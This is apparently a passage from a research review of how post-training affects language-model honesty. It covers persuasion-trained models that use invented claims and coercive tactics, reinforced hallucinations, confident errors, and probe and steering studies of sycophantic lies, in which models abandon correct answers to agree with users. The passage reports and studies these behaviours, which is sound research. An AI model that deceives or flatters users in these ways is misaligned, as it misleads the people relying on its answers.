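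Wei and colleagues next trained the models to recognise invented claims. The models became nearly perfect at this but still used almost as many misleading or coercive tactics. Penalising those tactics instead cut them by more than half, without making the models much better at spotting inventions. Recognition and behaviour changed largely independently, so even when a probe detects a clear signal that a claim is false, the model may still make that claim. This is an extreme test of the incentive, since the models were rewarded for persuasion itself and the juror wasn't human.

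Even rewarding correct answers can teach a model falsehoods. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six models on factual questions and rewarded them when the final answer was right. The reward reinforces the whole response, including any false statements in the reasoning. The models later chose these false statements in multiple-choice questions 4.83 percentage points more often than before training, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. Whether the model had retracted the statement in its reasoning made almost no difference. The models also became less likely to abstain when asked about these facts, although their accuracy on test questions rose. Errors reinforced this way could be harder for a probe to detect, because the model may increasingly recall them as facts.

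### Whether current training still has this effect

Reward models are still used. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chat model, optimises a learned reward model without collecting new human ratings. Evidence on how such training affects factual errors is mixed, partly because studies measure different things.

Studies with human participants give the clearest evidence that training can make a model more persuasive but less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and where it did so, factual accuracy fell. Some of the models had been trained specifically to persuade, so the result is better evidence of what such training can do than of how an ordinary assistant will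 behave.

Preference tuning may not be the main cause, however. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts, made a deliberately misaligned model better at changing people's attitudes. Preference optimisation afterwards added nothing. Li and colleagues had found something similar in four older models with up to 7 billion parameters, whose accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25 per cent on average over the whole process, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples in that study were answers that people had preferred, so a model could learn the raters' tastes by imitation before any reward model was involved.

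*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks confident errors through each stage of training. In one series of models, supervised fine-tuning raised them from 0.28 to 1.16 per cent of answers. Across Mistral and Llama models, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable answers multiplied them by up to 13.7. The study attributes this to more concentrated answer probabilities. Readers don't see those probabilities, so the study doesn't establish that the wording became more convincing.

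Other results favour tuning. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Preference tuning increased the number of factual claims that sources supported, but also the number of refusals. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then improved factual precision. The damage to calibration also seems reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further supervised training of a Qwen3 model on its own outputs reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 3.4 percentage points.

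Tuning can make a model more accurate while increasing the number of wrong answers it states confidently. Suppose tuning reduces a model's errors from 40 to 30 in every 100 answers, but raises the share of errors that it states confidently from a quarter to a half. The number of confident errors then rises from 10 to 15. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that instruction tuning and RLHF can worsen calibration even when accuracy improves, and that most benchmarks encourage guessing by scoring "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

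The style that developers choose can also affect a model's accuracy. According to the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer and found that the models made more factual errors and affirmed more false beliefs.

As a model becomes more accurate, people may become more likely to believe its remaining errors, even if it words them no differently. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI advisers persuaded people of false answers, and they were more persuasive if they had been helpful in earlier rounds.

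## How preference tuning changes internal representations

If a model gives more convincing wrong answers after tuning, it may have lost the internal signal that marked them as wrong, or it may still have the signal and use it differently. Researchers can investigate this by comparing activations before and after training. Most such studies compare a base model with a finished chat model, so they measure the combined effect of all post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and often reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

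### Four ways to compare two versions of a model

Tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a given dimension of the activations tends to keep much the same role. Researchers can therefore use a direction from one version directly in the other:

| Comparison | What a good match indicates |
|---|---|
| Apply the base model's probe to the chat model | The old direction still separates true from false |
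| Train a new probe on the chat model | A linear probe can still read truth, perhaps along a new direction |
| Measure the cosine between the two directions | The directions themselves have hardly moved |
| Steer the chat model with the base model's direction | Later layers still respond to the old direction |

If the old probe and a new one both fail, the signal may be gone, or it may be encoded in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

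If preference tuning raises every statement's score by the same amount, a probe that keeps its old threshold may classify every statement as true. Its accuracy can then fall, but its AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

### The factual direction carries over

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, made all four comparisons. They took difference-of-means directions from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, training on five sets of statements and testing on a sixth. These were the percentages classified correctly:

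| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Chat probe on chat model | Base probe on chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical elements | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

In the chat model, the base model's probe did better than the chat model's own probe on three of the six sets and was at most 2.3 points worse on the others. On the cities set, it worked much better in the chat model than in the base model. Post-training seems to have left the probe's direction in place while making true and false city statements easier to separate along it.

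The base model's directions also steered the chat model about as well as the chat model's own directions did. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch between "TRUE" and "FALSE", the chat model's own directions scored between 0.62 and 0.88. Replacing them with the base model's directions changed the score by at most 0.04. The results for Mistral-7B were similar.

Refusal behaved differently, which shows that the method can detect a change. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95 per cent. This may be partly because the base model refused only 21 per cent of these requests, so there was less of a refusal signal to find.

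Du and colleagues studied factual knowledge by copying activations between runs on true and false statements to find which layers and words most affected the model's judgment of whether a statement was true. Maps of these effects in the base and chat versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher. Copying activations from the base model into a tuned model almost always had the expected effect, but copying in the other direction often failed. Evidently, the tuned models could still use the base model's representations of facts but had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

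One study found no explanation for why post-training changes a model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen words. The study examined "entropy neurons", units in the last layer that make the output probabilities more or less concentrated without changing which word ranks first. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights. This rules out a new set of neurons as the cause, but tuning could still change how active the same neurons are, which a comparison of weights wouldn't reveal.

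Most of the statements came from the early datasets, where truth and credibility largely coincide, so the stable truth direction doesn't show whether these models represent the two separately.

### Sycophantic lies move away from factual falsehoods

Ying and colleagues found a larger change when they trained factual probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer for the one an expert user favours. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama, but only 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. The directions for factual truth and for sycophantic lying were also less similar in the chat models than in the base models.

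This is compatible with a stable factual direction, because the sycophantic answers can move while the factual statements stay where they are. Suppose activations have two dimensions, each with random variation of standard deviation 1:

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Average for true and false facts | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) |
| Average for honest and sycophantic answers | (0.45, 0.9) and (−0.45, −0.9) | (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, −1) |
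| Factual probe on facts | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Factual probe on sycophancy | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| New sycophancy probe on sycophancy | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The last three rows are AUROCs. The factual direction is (1, 0) in both models, so the old probe would pass all of Du and colleagues' tests. A new probe also detects sycophancy as well as before, and only the overlap between the two has shrunk.

The overlap wasn't large in the base models either. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.74 means the average scores for honest and sycophantic answers differ by about 0.9 standard deviations. For the chat models, the corresponding differences are about 0.4 and 0.3.

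The result also depends on how the researchers fit the probe. In two Qwen2.5 models, the shift appeared only when they penalised large probe weights more heavily. It's also hard to compare base and chat models entirely fairly, because a base model has no steady assistant persona that could give in to a user. If the base model reads the chat model's answers, it is processing text in which another speaker gave in. The two models may give in on different questions if the base model writes its own answers instead.

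### Does the shift make models sycophantic?

Ying and colleagues suggest that the new geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. This is possible, but they observed the two changes together and did not test whether one causes the other. Post-training changes many things at once, so it could make a model more agreeable and rearrange its activations through separate mechanisms. Greater agreeableness could also itself produce the new geometry.

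Pandey provides some evidence that behaviour can change without this kind of shift. He used DPO, a form of preference tuning, to train two chat models against sycophancy. Agreement with users' false claims fell from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, but the AUROC for transfer between sycophancy and ordinary false statements changed by less than 0.026 in both. A control run on neutral preferences changed it by less than 0.002. However, both models had already been post-trained, so an earlier shift could still have contributed to the sycophancy that DPO reduced.

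Sycophancy can also increase without much change in the components involved. Agreement was 3.6 times as common in the chat model Zephyr-7B as in its base model, Mistral-7B. But the correlation between each attention head's contribution to sycophancy and its contribution to judging false statements was 0.846 in Mistral and 0.848 in Zephyr.

Sycophancy probably does not originate in post-training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints, or saved versions, from 30 model series. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story and a verdict written as if it were the model's own, then had the user disagree. In most series, the model already tended to give in before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. After 2,000 steps of further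 pretraining on data that included instructions, the increase was 59 points. Post-training then typically changed the effect by about 11 points, in either direction.

These were mostly moral questions, and the models hadn't chosen the verdicts they were defending, so the results may not apply directly to Ying and colleagues' science questions. But the results still make it unlikely that one geometric change during post-training explains sycophancy in general.

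A direct test would change only the geometry and measure whether the model gave in more often. Using a probe's score as a training target would be risky because it can make the probe less reliable without making the model honest.

### Agreement and truth as separate signals

A model can repeat a user's claim because it is right or even though it is wrong. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions for these two kinds of agreement and for flattery. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the models could answer correctly when asked neutrally. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, repeating "5" is sycophantic agreement, whereas repeating a user's correct answer of "6" is genuine agreement. Adding "You are brilliant" to either reply makes it sycophantic praise.

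In the chat model Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both in all layers. Averaged across layers, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the other two behaviours by at most 1.0 point.

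These directions need not come from a dedicated sycophancy signal. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the repeated claim is true, so a general agreement signal and a truth signal could produce the same results. Suppose that

h = μ + a·g + τ·t

where a is +1 if the model agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and τ is +1 if its answer is true and −1 if it is false. The vectors g and t are the directions for agreement and truth. If all four combinations are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three groups from each kind of agreement gives directions proportional to

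sycophantic agreement: g − t

genuine agreement: g + t

If g and t are at right angles, the cosine between these directions is

(|g|² − |t|²) / (|g|² + |t|²)

This value is close to 1 in early layers if they encode the agreement but not yet whether the claim is true. It falls towards 0 as the truth signal becomes as strong as the agreement signal. Steering along g − t makes the model more likely to agree and more likely to give a false answer. These two effects favour the same reply only when the user is wrong, so steering should have little effect on agreement with users who are right.

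If this account is right, the model still represents the user's claim as false while repeating it. But the false claims here are obvious errors, so t could again be a signal of credibility.

The same account also predicts that a direction computed by comparing agreement with disagreement, regardless of truth, will be mostly g. Steering against it should then reduce correct agreement as well as sycophancy. Buchan (2026) found this in Llama-3-8B in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*. He tested each topic in separate conversations with users who held opposite views, such as one who thinks cats are better than dogs and another who thinks the opposite. The prompt told the model to answer like a friend in casual conversation. On seven of the 25 topics, the model usually agreed with both sides, which Buchan counted as sycophancy.

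Steering towards disagreement cut agreement on those topics by 89 per cent. It also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 to 20 per cent in the main comparisons. A test of only users' false claims would have missed this drop, because even before steering the model rarely agreed with claims such as that the Earth is flat.

Steering may do more harm relative to its benefit in ordinary use. With a neutral prompt instead of the friendly one, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5 per cent before steering, so there was little sycophancy to remove. Steering at half the original strength still cut agreement with correct facts from 100 to 70 per cent.

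Buchan also found that activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along largely different directions, although steering affected both groups. He takes this to mean that a model can represent a distinction that simple steering can't exploit. But most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, such as tea or coffee, so the two groups also differed in whether there was a fact to agree with. A truth signal may also have helped the model keep agreeing with facts despite the steering.

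### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's stated opinion changes a model's answer. They chose multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user suggested a wrong option. They then copied the last token's activations from the run without an opinion into the run with one, one layer at a time, to find the layers at which this restored the correct answer.

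Other things besides a user's opinion can change which letter a model chooses, so for comparison the experiment included a version of each question that swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. The model then had to choose a new letter for the same answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying activations affected the letter-swapped run only from layer 17, when the model retrieves its answer, but it already affected the run with an opinion around layer 12. The user's opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model settled on an answer.

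A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the user's opinion. Restoring the outputs of four of them to their values without an opinion reduced sycophantic answers on these questions from 100 to 13.5 per cent. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described an answer without naming it, for example "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, more heads shared this role.

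These heads seem to carry a pointer to the option the user prefers, not the answer itself. Copying a head's output into an unrelated question made the first user's preferred answer only slightly more likely. The effect was about five times as large for heads in later layers that retrieve answers.

Switching off the heads that Pandey found, which respond to false claims, made Gemma-2-2B more sycophantic, while switching off the opinion heads made models less sycophantic. A model may therefore have one signal for which answer the user believes and another for whether the claim is wrong.

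When a user only asked "Are you sure?", the model used a substantially different set of heads than when the user stated a preferred answer. Several of these heads encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think they suppress it. Reducing one form of sycophancy may therefore leave the other intact.

They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the base model already had most of this mechanism, including seven of the chat model's ten strongest opinion heads. The average effect of those ten heads rose from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116 in the chat model, on a scale where 1 would fully restore the original answer. The ten strongest answer-retrieval heads had an average effect of about 0.12 in both models.

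The doubling probably overstates the change, because picking the strongest heads in the chat model favours heads that scored higher there by chance. Across all the early heads, effects in the chat model increased 1.33 times as steeply as in the base model. This still suggests post-training amplified the influence of the user's opinion while leaving answer retrieval almost unchanged.

### What each stage of training changes

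These comparisons don't show that preference tuning alone caused the changes. Ying and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, compared base models with finished chat models. Pandey calls the update from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 an "RLHF refresh", but Meta updated all of post-training. Du and colleagues included models that had only supervised fine-tuning. But their fine-tuned Llama came from an open recipe called Tülu 3, while their finished Llama came from Meta, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning either.

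Supervised fine-tuning accounts for much of the change in studies that follow one model through successive training stages. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo-2 7B kept track of information given earlier in its prompt, rather than how it represents truth. A probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The model's own recall errors in 400 attempts fell from 194 to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 49 after preference tuning and 48 after reinforcement learning.

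Preference tuning can change which questions a model gives in on under pressure. Huang and Cai measured how well an earlier checkpoint predicted the finished model's pattern of yielding, beyond what its answers without pressure already predicted. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 means the earlier checkpoint's pattern adds nothing. For the standard chat version of OLMo-3 7B, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning scored 0.53 and the one after DPO scored 0.92, so DPO changed the pattern considerably. For the version trained to reason at length, the scores were 0.89 and 0.91, so DPO changed little.

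Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages seems to preserve more of the base model's pattern. In five versions of OLMo-3 7B trained this way, the base model's score was between 0.33 and 0.94. On a similar measure, the base model's score was at most 0.15 for six models trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model outputs without obviously changing what a probe can read. In a version of OLMo-3 7B trained on programming tasks, recall of information from the prompt fell from 59 to 51 per cent over 2,400 steps, while the accuracy of newly trained probes showed no clear trend. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers, unlike supervised fine-tuning or DPO, steadily reduced the number of dimensions over which a Llama model's activations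 spread. This can affect how well a probe transfers, even if the direction it uses stays the same.

Among studies that compare training stages, *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) comes closest to testing credibility. AlDahoul and Zaki asked OLMo-2 32B whether political claims were true, varying only the job of the person who posted each claim. The base model was slightly less likely to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job, such as line cook, than when the poster was an accountant or executive. After supervised fine-tuning, it was slightly more likely to do so. Both differences were well under one percentage point, but the reversal appeared again on claims chosen for a second test.

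Probes could identify the poster's job almost perfectly at every stage, so training hadn't made the job easier to detect in the model's representations. In the base model's later layers, the direction for a lower-status job had a cosine of −0.24 with the direction for false claims, and this opposition disappeared after supervised fine-tuning. Steering along the job direction shifted the base model towards "true" and the tuned model towards "false", by about as much as changing the job itself did. The shift towards "false" grew during DPO and again in the final stage. This is stronger causal evidence than there is for the sycophancy shift, because AlDahoul and Zaki tested how the direction affected the model's verdicts both before and after training.

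Post-training doesn't always cause the reversal. Applied to the same Llama-3.1 70B base model, the Tülu 3 recipe produced more doubt about posters with lower-status jobs, while Meta's own training did not. None of the seven commercial models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested in October 2026 showed more doubt about these posters, and one, Claude Haiku 4.5, was clearly more lenient towards them.
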